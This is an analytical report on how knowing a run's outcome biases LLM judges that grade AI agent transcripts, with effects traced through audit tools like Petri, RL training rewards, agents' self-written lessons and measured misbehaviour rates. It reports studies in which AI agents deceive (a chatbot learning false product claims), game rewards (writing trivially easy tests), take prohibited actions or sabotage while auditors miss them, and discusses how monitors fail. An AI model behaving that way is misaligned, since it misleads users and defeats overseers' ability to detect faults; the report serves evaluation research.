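Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the open-source audit tool Petri in October 2025. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An "auditor" model simulates a situation, plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a version that was built with the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team and includes more than 170 starting scenarios.

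According to Petri's *Scorer* page, the judge reads the complete conversation from the target model's perspective, including what each action returned. Two of the default measures are "concerning", which covers doing something concretely concerning or dangerous, and "needs attention", which covers anything that warrants attention for any reason. Neither definition requires harm to have happened. The sample criteria in Petri's *Customize judge* tutorial similarly ask the judge to rate *attempts* to disable or bypass oversight and the *potential* for real-world harm.

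These criteria grade destructive or overreaching actions mainly by the conduct itself and the harm it could have caused. Words such as "attempts" and "deceptive" bring in intent, and actual damage has no special role. This is closer to the decision-time standard than a rule about data loss would be, but judges must still estimate what might have happened, and hindsight bias distorts such estimates. A judge that has just read about the lost results may think the potential for harm was obvious. The phrase "for any reason" is also broad enough to cover the loss alone.

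Broad criteria make sense if the score only helps people decide what to read. Anthropic's original description of Petri presents the judge's scores as a way for researchers to search for the most interesting transcripts. This makes the ranking important. Anthropic reports that in a later experiment with three models acting as saboteurs, its automated auditor identified only one. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. If a harmless ending lowers the score of a reckless run, nobody may read the transcript.

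Stakes also affect which situations researchers test. For one set of simulated deployments, Anthropic chose settings where an agent's failures "would plausibly be harmful". This choice comes before the agent acts, so it does not reward or penalize the agent for luck.

The outcome of a simulated test can be weaker evidence about the agent's conduct, because the auditor may not specify what a folder contained until after the agent has deleted it. If the auditor then invents a loss to make the test more revealing, that loss is no more evidence of carelessness than the ending written for an outcome-swapped pair. The same caution applies to the simulated tools that Nöther and colleagues used.

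Petri could also help measure the bias. Its auditor can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and continue it differently, so a researcher could use the auditor to write two endings for the same deletion.

### Hindsight in the case file

Even a judge that never sees the ending may read material written by someone who knew it. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where developers build tests for diagnostic agents from old hospital records. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, whose comparison of case descriptions appeared earlier, also traces how knowledge of the diagnosis gets into such tests. The researchers used records of 27,489 emergency admissions and examined three routes:

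- A simulator that invents results for tests the hospital never ran may know the final diagnosis.
- The simulator may also read a patient history written after the diagnosis.
- The case description that the agent reads may come from notes written after the diagnosis.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* reports that the first route, which benchmark developers have worried about most, mattered least. Telling five simulators the diagnosis changed how strongly their laboratory results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points. The case description had a much larger effect, producing the accuracy gaps described earlier. A repeat with other patients found somewhat smaller gaps.

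A filter meant to reject summaries that stated the diagnosis removed 34.6% of all summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Even with those words deleted, symptoms can reveal the diagnosis. For example, "melena" means black stools and points to bleeding in the gut. Writing style explains little of the gap, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Benchmark text also raised the scores of six agents that could order tests, but barely changed their ranking.

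Judges of agent transcripts receive similar supporting material. The judge in Nöther and colleagues' system may receive a description of the bad action the test was designed to provoke. Zhang and colleagues give theirs a description of the task's risks. When automated judges disagree or are unsure, Asif and colleagues send the case to a person, who sees the judges' labels and confidence scores along with the evidence. This material can be necessary, since a judge may not know which actions are dangerous in an unfamiliar system, but it also directs the grader's attention to particular parts of the transcript.

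In the build server example, the supporting note might read "tests whether the agent deletes irreplaceable data". The agent never saw that note, but a judge that has seen it would treat any old folder as a trap. This effect would be equally strong in versions A and B, so a researcher could not detect it by comparing an outcome-swapped pair and would have to vary the note as well.

### How a loss could turn an honest error into a violation

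A loss might affect both the severity of a judge's grade and the kind of misbehaviour it identifies. No published experiment appears to have followed a misbehaviour classifier through the whole process, so the sequence below is a hypothesis. It assumes version B and the labels "acceptable", "honest error" and "misaligned".

1. **The loss starts a search for a cause.** As described earlier, the judge goes back through the folder listing for something the agent missed.
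2. **An ordinary detail becomes a warning.** The folder has a colleague's name on it, as do most folders on the server. After the loss, the name seems to show that somebody was still using it.
3. **The ambiguous request becomes clear.** "Free some space" now seems to mean "remove only what is certainly rubbish". Under the rules from Nöther and colleagues, the agent should confirm an irreversible action if the task did not clearly imply it. A judge could decide that the request clearly implied deleting old folders in version A and that it did not in version B.
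4. **A missing check becomes a fault.** Because the agent did not ask, the label moves from "acceptable" to "honest error".
5. **A missed warning becomes an ignored one.** If the warning now looks obvious, the judge may assume that the agent noticed it and went ahead anyway. The label then moves to "misaligned". The side-effect effect could push in the same direction.

The experiment with false expert notes gives the third step some indirect support, since a note changed how a judge interpreted the same footnote. The final step is the most speculative but also the easiest to prevent, because the agent's reasoning may show that it believed the folder was abandoned. A judge that cannot see the reasoning has to infer what the agent knew from its actions, and the loss can distort that inference.

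The judge may be harsher in version B because the loss made it read more carefully. For example, it may have noticed only in B that the listing showed someone had edited a file in the folder that morning. In that case, the harsher verdict is correct and the judge missed a warning in A. One way to check is to show that detail, along with similar details from other folders, to a reviewer who doesn't know the ending. If the reviewer also picks it out as a reason to stop, it was probably a real warning.

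### How a harmless result could hide a reckless act

A judge that reads carefully for faults only after a loss would miss careless agents that got lucky. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 deletions are careless and 60 of those cause a loss, so the judge would miss the other 140, or 70% of the careless deletions.

In the earlier example, an agent deletes a folder labelled "do not delete" that nobody needed. Nothing prompts the judge to go back to the label, and if the judge does notice it, the harmless outcome suggests that the label was out of date. Under the rubric from Nöther and colleagues, ignoring an explicit signal to pause should score a 2. But a judge influenced by the outcome could treat the deletion as a minor assumption that turned out to be correct and give it a 4, and the run would then not be counted in the study's headline figure.

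Zhang and colleagues show how much a grader can miss if it checks only whether the agent completed the harm. They ran the same harmful requests with and without the extra instructions. Of 151 runs that were safe without the instructions, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent took at least one prohibited action but never achieved the harmful goal, so a grader that checked only the goal would have passed them. These agents were responding to harmful requests, so the figure does not measure how often graders excuse reckless work on ordinary tasks.

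### Whether judges follow their instructions

A published prompt shows what its designers wanted the judge to do, but the judge may not do it. Wang and Gao gave four language models the same prompt, which told them not to flag a run merely because harm was conceivable. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still flagged 196 of 250 safe runs, while GLM-5.2 flagged 5 of the 237 for which it returned a valid verdict. Qwen3-Next flagged 1 of 240 safe runs but missed 113 of the 171 unsafe runs it judged. These totals don't show whether any of the models gave too much weight to outcomes.

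High overall accuracy doesn't rule out outcome bias. The judge used by Nöther and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 197 of 200 runs (98.5%). If only ten of the 200 runs combined a careful decision with a bad result, or a reckless one with a good result, all three disagreements could be among those ten. The judge would then be wrong in 30% of the cases where outcome bias matters.

A single grade, like the one in Nöther and colleagues' study, cannot show whether the judge assessed the agent's process separately from the outcome. The language-model judges in Wang and Gao's study make this easier to check because they report authorisation, safety, severity and overall risk in separate fields. If such a judge read both versions of the build-server transcript, its severity rating should be higher for version B, but its answer on authorisation should stay the same, since the user gave the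 agent the same permission in both.

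## Effects on training rewards and on lessons agents write for themselves

A verdict on a finished run can affect later runs. Developers use verdicts as rewards when they train agents, and some agents write lessons from their past runs and read them before the next task. If a run's outcome biases the verdict or the lesson, that bias can influence later decisions, which agents make before the outcome is known.

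### How a verdict becomes a reward

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, compares a group of attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

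Suppose the agent on the build server attempts the task four times, and each time it makes every reasonable check and deletes the folder. The judge gives a reward of 1 to the three attempts that end well and 0 to the one that ends in a loss. GRPO turns these rewards into +0.58 for each lucky attempt and −1.73 for the unlucky one. The four numbers add up to zero and the agent did the same thing each time, so it learns almost nothing from the group about whether to delete.

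The result is different if the agent can also choose a safer option. Imagine that deleting after reasonable checks turns out well 90% of the time. The judge approves the deletion 95% of the time after a good result and 60% of the time after a bad one, and each approval earns a reward of 1. The expected reward for deleting is then:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

If the agent always asks the user for permission, nothing goes wrong, and the judge approves 93% of the time, rejecting the other cases because it rates the question unnecessary. Asking therefore gets an average reward of 0.93, and training favours it over deleting. A judge that was not shown the results would approve the deletion 95% of the time, so training would favour deleting.

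Deleting is the better choice if a loss would set the work back five hours and asking would take one, because the expected loss from deleting is half an hour. The outcome-sensitive judge would train this agent to ask when it shouldn't.

The bias changes which option earns more only when their rewards are close. At the 5% loss rate that earlier sections assumed for careful deletions, deleting would earn 0.9325, still slightly more than asking. Asking earns more once the loss rate exceeds about 5.7%.

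Careless deletions could also earn too much reward. If a harmless ending raises the judge's approval rate for them from 20% to 50%, and 70% of them end harmlessly, their average reward is at least 0.35 instead of 0.20. That is still far below the average reward for the other options, so in this example the extra reward would slow the agent's learning without making careless deletion the best policy.

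### Whether luck averages out

Averaging over thousands of training runs evens out good and bad luck, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by the judge's penalty for bad outcomes. The average reward for deleting is 0.95 minus 0.35 times the share of runs that end badly. Over a few runs that share might be 0% or 30%, which makes the average reward noisy. Over many runs the share settles at 10% and the average reward at 0.915, which is 0.035 too low.

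More runs therefore average out the noise but not the shortfall. If each verdict is yes or no, the gap between 0.915 and 0.93 reaches two standard errors after about 2,500 attempts of each kind. A longer training run makes the agent more likely to learn the wrong preference.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of the true reward. Outcome bias adds to both the bias term and the noise, in amounts that depend on the options available to the agent.

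If every option goes badly equally often, and the judge reacts to bad results in the same way each time, the bias lowers every option's reward by the same amount, which adds noise but doesn't change their ranking. Random errors also preserve the ranking. If a fault reversed 20% of a result-blind judge's verdicts at random, deleting would earn 0.770 and asking 0.758. But if one option goes badly more often than another, the bias can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Asking permission almost never leads to a loss, so it avoids nearly all of the penalty.

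In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a grader whose errors they controlled. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final performance. Rejecting correct answers in one format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. But when the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right one, performance stopped improving early. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up output, and performance collapsed.

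A judge that rejects a sound deletion after a loss makes the same kind of error as the grader that rejected a format. But the models could switch to another format without any drawback, while the agent on the build server can avoid rejection only by asking, which wastes an hour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grading errors, concludes that the harm depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Although an agent cannot reproduce good luck, it can learn to choose options that rarely expose it to bad luck. The review also notes that random errors, despite the reassuring results on them, can lower final performance when training is short and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

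In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied a choice much like the one between deleting and asking. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5.

One judge, set to accept only answers it rated almost certain to be correct, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model trained on its verdicts then answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions outside its training set about former-state capitals it could previously name. The model could still name most of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

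Yue and Vance then changed only the twelve verdicts, using a more lenient grader. The model refused 5% of the capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Random rejections at the same overall strictness removed only 4% to 5%. In another test, a grader rewarded wrong answers according to an arbitrary code. The models memorised those answers for the training questions, but on new questions they matched the code no more often than chance.

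The judge's doubts about former states didn't come from outcomes, so Yue and Vance did not measure outcome bias. Their results do suggest that outcome bias would matter most when losses follow a recognisable kind of action, such as deleting without asking. It might also be hard to notice. Models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections, so the totals did not show that one category had almost disappeared.

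### When the reward is supposed to depend on results

Developers often want to reward results. In the example above, training with a reward equal to the hours saved or lost would correctly favour deleting, because deleting loses half an hour on average and asking loses one hour.

The outcome-sensitive judge penalises a loss too heavily relative to a needless question. Compared with a successful deletion, a loss lowers its approval by 0.35 and asking lowers it by 0.02. It therefore treats a loss as 17.5 times as bad as asking, when the true ratio is five. The agent learns to ask once the risk of loss passes 5.7%, although asking is worthwhile only above 20%. A judge that barely penalised losses but did penalise needless questions would train an agent to ask too rarely.

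Some training methods deliberately show the grader how a run ended. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among an agent's steps, describes several that evaluate each step after the run ends. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model evaluate the steps given a successful outcome.

In one such method, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, hindsight clearly helped. The agents answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After each run, a language model read the whole transcript and the correct answer, then labelled every search good or bad. For an agent with 7 billion parameters, the average score on four sets of questions was:

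- 35.3% when the reward depended only on the final answer and its format
- 36.6% when the reward also used labels from a critic that saw the transcript but not the correct answer
- 38.4% when the critic saw both

The critic had to identify useful searches, and luck played little part in this because a search that finds nothing relevant in a fixed copy of Wikipedia will find nothing relevant when repeated. If an agent deletes a folder that somebody turns out to need, that outcome is much weaker evidence about whether deleting the next folder will cause harm.

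Hiding results from the evaluator can also do harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on feedback from a language model that played the customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for instance that a product had 8K resolution. When the customer saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating the conversation, both satisfaction and real value rose. A judge that stops reading at the deletion might have a similar weakness, because an agent could win its approval by writing confidently that the folder is abandoned.

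In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend that, for future systems whose plans people cannot fully understand, an overseer should reward each action according to how useful it expects the action to be, without using what actually happened. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write trivially easy tests under ordinary training, but not with the recommended method. The researchers report that such multi-step exploits can return if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes.

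The two recommendations are compatible if the evaluator uses only results that the agent cannot manipulate. The chatbot could influence the simulated purchase result only through the customer's choice, while the programming agent wrote the tests that determined its own reward. Neither study tested what happens to sound decisions that end badly through luck.

### Step labels inferred from final answers

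A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one requires many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive, so researchers often infer the labels from results. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model continues the solution several times from each step. The label for that step is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, or whether any of them does.

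*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two characteristic errors in this method. A wrong step gets credit if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets blamed if the model makes a mistake afterwards. Between 61.0% and 66.5% of the simpler yes-or-no labels matched human labels, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Stronger models and more continuations did not solve the problem. As with the biased reward, a larger sample reduces the noise but does not remove an error that comes from what the label measures.

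The errors also affected the reward models trained on these labels. The researchers used a language model to find continuations in which a later step corrected the step being labelled, and stopped counting those continuations as successes. After this change, a reward model's average score for locating errors and recognising correct solutions rose from 30.4 to 44.3 out of 100.

Researchers also use such labels to train judges. In *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a solution up to a given step, reasons about that step and receives a reward if its verdict matches the inferred label. It does not see how the solution ends, so the ending cannot influence its verdict. It learns to predict how solutions usually go from that point, which is closer to the decision-time standard than judging by a single result.

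For agents, this advantage depends on how the simulator handles facts the agent doesn't know. If the folder always contains a colleague's only copy of some results, every continuation after the deletion ends in a loss. Even a careful deletion would then get the worst possible label, however many continuations the researcher sampled. To measure the risk given what the agent knew when it acted, the researcher would have to vary the folder's contents across continuations in realistic proportions.

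Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that Monte Carlo labels depend on what comes after a step, not on whether the step is correct. Their alternative assumes that a solution is correct if every step is correct, and wrong otherwise. The reward model then learns from final answers alone which step is most likely to be wrong. This is reasonable in mathematics, the subject of their experiments, because a wrong answer means that some step was wrong. It would not suit the build server, where a loss can follow a run without mistakes, because the reward model would have to mark a step in version B as faulty even if the agent had done everything right.

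### Lessons from chance outcomes

An agent can also learn from a verdict without training, by writing a lesson and reading it before a later run. Striking failures may influence the lesson too much. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a language model asked to improve a control policy gave too much weight to vivid worst-case runs and over-corrected policies that already worked well. Showing it a typical run and summary statistics reduced the problem. This over-correction is not necessarily outcome bias, because a very bad run may contain bad decisions as well as bad luck.

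*Lessons from Luck* separates decisions from luck by assigning the outcomes. The study used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data, and two tools that could do it. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The gap was always too large for one more success or failure to change which tool was better.

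Each setting had four versions of a scripted previous run, in which the agent chose the better or the worse tool and then either succeeded or met a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from each version, using ReasoningBank's instructions for successes or failures. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and one stored note, and named the tool it would use next. The note was one of the following:

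- the lesson from the run that the session had just read about
- the lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome
- a true but irrelevant fact
- a bare instruction to use the worse tool

The researchers fixed their analysis plan before collecting data. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Some notes were written under revised instructions, which reduced the harmful effect but did not eliminate it.

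After the better tool failed by chance, agents given the resulting lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for agents given an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success. The lesson had this effect only when paired with a reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, agents given the same failure lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

A failure raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 11.2 percentage points more when the session held the lesson than when it held an irrelevant note (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). This comparison isolates the lesson's contribution. For lucky successes of the worse tool, the equivalent difference was only 0.2 points, and sessions chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The log may explain this asymmetry, since it contained strong evidence against the worse tool. ReasoningBank's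 instruction for failures may also contribute, because a request to explain why the run failed implies that something needs to change.

In half of the settings, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those settings and 18.1 points in the others. Without that statement, a recent failure might indicate a fault that is still present, so switching tools is not clearly a mistake. If the tools normally succeed 85% and 60% of the time, switching makes sense when there is more than about a 29% chance that the better tool is still completely broken. But the failure was already known in the session, and the lesson added no new evidence of such a fault. The 4.2-point effect is more clearly an error because the statement in the log ruled out a lasting fault.

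The models differed widely in how often they chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

| Model | With an irrelevant note | With the lesson from the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% |
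| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |

Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they used them. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed the bare instruction to use the worse tool, yet lessons from chance failures influenced both. A developer who tested only whether an agent resists planted instructions would have missed the problem in these two models.

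The printed examples suggest that the model writing the lesson did not always blame the original decision. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised trying the other backup tool immediately within the same run if the first one failed, but in the next session the agent applied this advice to its first choice in a new run. This looks more like a misapplied recovery plan than outcome bias, which would explain a lesson that wrongly criticised the choice of the better tool. The study didn't measure how often each occurred. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 described one failure as "expected variance" in its lesson and recommended keeping the more reliable tool.

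These errors do modest immediate harm on average. With success rates of 85% and 60%, choosing the worse tool 11.2 points more often would raise the failure rate of the next run by about 2.8 percentage points. That increase would occur only after the better tool fails, which happens in 15% of its runs. The harm could be greater with Qwen 3.8 Max, or if an agent kept the lesson and reacted to it after each new failure. It could be smaller in a system that retrieves many lessons, some of which give better advice. *Lessons from Luck* tested only the effect of reading a single lesson once.

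### The missing training run

As of December 2026, no published training run appears to show an agent's behaviour changing *because* its judge was outcome-biased. Separate experiments support the claims that knowing the result can change a judge's scores and that errors in a judge's scores can change what a model learns.

In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents played text-based games and then rated each of their own actions as good or bad after seeing the whole run. The Llama model overvalued checking which items it was carrying. Training on these ratings raised that action from 8.5% to 24.3% of the model's actions. This shows that a bias in retrospective grading can change an agent's behaviour, but the model favoured a type of action, not actions that happened to end well.

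The remedy in that study made the ratings depend more on outcomes. It gave the model an extra reward when the share of actions it rated as good was close to the share of the task it had completed. If a run achieved nothing, rating half of its actions as good earned −0.6, while rating a tenth of them as good earned the maximum of 1. The overvalued action fell to 14.3%, and the agents completed more tasks. This pressure to mark down the steps of failed runs may do little harm in a game where failure usually reflects poor play, but it could be a problem where good decisions often fail by chance.

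The closest comparison of two training runs is in *CriticSearch*, which trained an agent with a critic that saw the correct answer and with one that didn't. However, both critics saw how the search continued, and the paper measured how well the agent answered questions, not whether it became too cautious.

Training settings would also affect the size of any change. Many methods penalise an agent for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each option by exp(reward/β), then rescales them to add up to one. The reward gap of 0.015 in the build-server example would multiply the odds of asking by 1.08 with the β of 0.2 that Yue and Vance used, and by more than three million with the 0.001 used in *CriticSearch*. Neither figure is a forecast, because GRPO rescales rewards and real training stops before reaching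 the ideal solution, but a small bias could have a negligible or a very large effect.

A direct test could use the build server with randomly chosen folder contents and known odds of a loss. A researcher would train three copies of the same agent with the same judge:

1. For one copy, the judge sees the complete transcript.
2. For another, it sees the transcript only up to the agent's decision to delete or ask.
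3. For the last, it also stops there, but the researcher adds random rejections until it approves as many runs overall as the judge that sees everything.

The judge should know the odds and see everything the agent saw, for the reasons given earlier. The researcher would then give the copies new tasks in which the expected loss is too small to justify asking. If the copy trained on complete transcripts asked more often than both other copies, outcome bias would have shifted what it learned. If it asked only as often as the copy trained with random rejections, the endings would have added little more than noise to its training.

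## Effects on measured misbehaviour rates and comparisons between models

Developers also use verdicts to calculate how often agents misbehave. *Wink* (2026) describes language-model classifiers that label misbehaviour by coding agents in everyday use. The classifiers found misbehaviour in around 29% of a fixed set of transcripts. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 strayed from its instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had more infinite loops and failed tool calls.

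A comparison of two models' measured misbehaviour rates is fair only if the classifiers make similar errors on both models. If outcomes affect a classifier's judgements, its errors will differ between the models whenever one model's runs end badly more often.

### From verdicts to a measured rate

A judge flags some runs because it detects a real violation and others because it mistakes an acceptable action for one. The measured rate is therefore:

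measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose an agent violates its rules in 10% of runs, and the judge detects 60% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of runs without one. The judge then correctly flags 6% of all runs and wrongly flags 4.5%, so the measured rate is 10.5%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed violations and the false alarms nearly cancel.

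Now let both error rates depend on how the run ended. The figures below are invented:

| | After a harmless result | After a harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
| Runs flagged if 10% are violations | 10.5% | 36% |

Two agents each violate in 10% of runs. For reasons unrelated to their conduct, 10% of the low-loss agent's runs end badly and 40% of the high-loss agent's do. Their measured rates are:

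- low-loss agent: 0.9 × 10.5% + 0.1 × 36% = 13.05%, or about 13.1%
- high-loss agent: 0.6 × 10.5% + 0.4 × 36% = 20.7%

The high-loss agent appears to misbehave nearly 60% more often, although the two behave equally well. False alarms account for 6.75 points of the 7.65-point gap because nine in ten runs are acceptable. The relative distortion is larger when violations are rare. If both agents violated in 1% of runs, the measured rates would be 8.1% and 15.6%.

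The judge can also rank the agents in the wrong order. If the high-loss agent never violated, its measured rate would still be 15%, higher than the rate for the low-loss agent, which violates in one run out of ten.

### Test environments that differ in how much damage they allow

With these error rates and a true misbehaviour rate of 10%, the measured rate is 10.5% plus 0.255 times the share of runs that end badly. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share raises the measured rate by about 2.6 points.

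The share of bad endings depends heavily on the environment. Deleting the wrong folder harms nobody on a build server with automatic backups, but it can destroy a colleague's results on a server without them. If a company introduced backups and bad endings fell from 40% to 10%, its measured misbehaviour rate would fall from 20.7% to 13.1% with no change in the agent. The measured rate could also rise if the company gave a newer model more consequential work, even if that model behaved no worse.

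Results from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even if the same judge graded both, because one test designer may fill the server with irreplaceable files while another may use folders that nobody needs.

Giving both agents the same tasks in the same environment removes this source of error, but not all of the distortion. As with training rewards, a judge that marks agents down for losses will still score an agent that always asks first higher than one that deletes after reasonable checks.

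### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Researchers who know how often a judge errs can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form needed for failure rates:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

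Researchers estimate the two error rates by running the judge on a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have already labelled. In the example, the judge has an average detection rate of 63% and an average false alarm rate of 7.5% on the low-loss agent's runs. The agent's corrected misbehaviour rate is therefore (13.05 − 7.5) / (63 − 7.5) = 10%, which matches its true rate.

The same error rates give the high-loss agent a corrected rate of (20.7% − 7.5%) / 0.555 = 23.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 20.7%. The judge's false alarm rate on this agent is 15%, so subtracting 7.5% removes only half as many false alarms as it should. Dividing by 0.555 then enlarges the remaining error.

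Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when a judge's error rates from a calibration set can be reused for new runs. The true violation rate may differ between the two, but the judge must be equally likely to flag a violation in both, and equally likely to flag an acceptable run. An outcome-sensitive judge fails this condition when the share of bad endings changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in content moderation, where the correction is inaccurate if the labelling model's errors depend on how risky or widely seen an item is.

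*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the size of the error. For two agents with the same true rate, the error is the gap between their measured rates divided by the calibration agent's *J*, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Here the error is 7.65 / 0.555, or 13.8 points. *J* is small when the judge is poor at telling violations from acceptable runs, so the same gap then produces a larger error.

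Comparing *J* between models before sharing a calibration set, as Fiedler recommends, would give little warning here, because *J* is 55.5 points for the low-loss agent and 57 for the high-loss one. A bad ending makes the judge more likely to report misbehaviour whether or not it occurred, so the detection and false alarm rates both rise and the difference between them barely changes. Fiedler notes that a stable *J* is not sufficient and also advises reporting the two rates separately, which would show the false alarm rate doubling from 7.5% to 15%.

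Real judges' error rates can differ enough between the models they assess to reverse a comparison. Fiedler had two judges assess the reasoning of two small models on multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction calibrated on Qwen put it 33 points behind.

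*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that calibrating each judge on one agent's labelled transcripts and applying the correction to another agent raised the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The corrected comparison was worse than the raw one in 58.3% of 180 cases. The researchers attribute this to differences in the judges' error rates between agents, but the reported results do not show whether outcomes caused those differences.

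### Correcting separately for each outcome

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to handle other influences on a judge, such as the length of a response. Researchers would divide the runs into groups, estimate the judge's error rates in each group, correct each group separately and then combine the results. The same approach works for outcomes:

- harmless endings: (10.5 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 10%
- harmful endings: (36 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 10%

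Both agents then have a corrected rate of 10%, whatever their mix of endings. The method still works if violations cause more bad endings than acceptable actions do. The corrected rate would then correctly be higher among the harmful runs, and weighting the groups by size would give the right total. The method assumes that the judge's error rates within each group are the same for both agents. That assumption may fail if "harmful" covers both a lost hour and a lost month of work, and one agent causes more of the larger losses.

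The extra labels take a lot of work to collect. Only 1% of the low-loss agent's runs are violations that also end badly, so a random sample of 500 would contain about five. Researchers can sample more runs with bad endings, since they know the ending before anyone labels the run. Suppose they label 150 runs of each kind and use these labels to correct the high-loss agent's rate. The 95% interval would be 10% plus or minus about 6.5 percentage points by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

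If people instead labelled 300 random runs by the high-loss agent, the interval would be only about 3.4 points either side, without using the judge. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. The correction saves work mainly when one calibration set is used for many agents, which is also when it is riskiest to assume that error rates are stable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting only where the calibration data cover the new runs, and otherwise reporting a range of possible rates.

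No correction can help if the judge flags nothing, because the formula gives zero or less when the measured rate is zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Outcome bias did not cause this, since the gate ignored the judge's quality scores. But a judge that excused every harmless violation would also produce a measured rate of zero in an environment where violations never cause harm.

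### When the human labels share the bias

Every correction so far assumes the human labels are right. If the labellers also read how each run ended, they may make the same errors as the judge.

Take the extreme case. After a harmless ending, the labellers are always right. After a harmful one, they recognise every violation but also mislabel 30% of acceptable runs as violations, and these are exactly the runs that the judge wrongly flags. The high-loss agent's runs then give these results:

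| | Labellers who did not see the ending | Labellers who saw the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's false alarm rate after harm | 30% | 0% |
| Judge's detection rate after harm | 90% | 97% |
| Judge's overall agreement with the labels | 84% | 95% |
| Corrected rate for the high-loss agent | 10% | 21% |

The error that the judge shares with the labels makes it look more accurate. Its false alarms count as correct detections, and its agreement with the labels rises by 11 points. Correcting separately for each outcome no longer helps, because 37% of the runs with harmful endings are labelled as violations.

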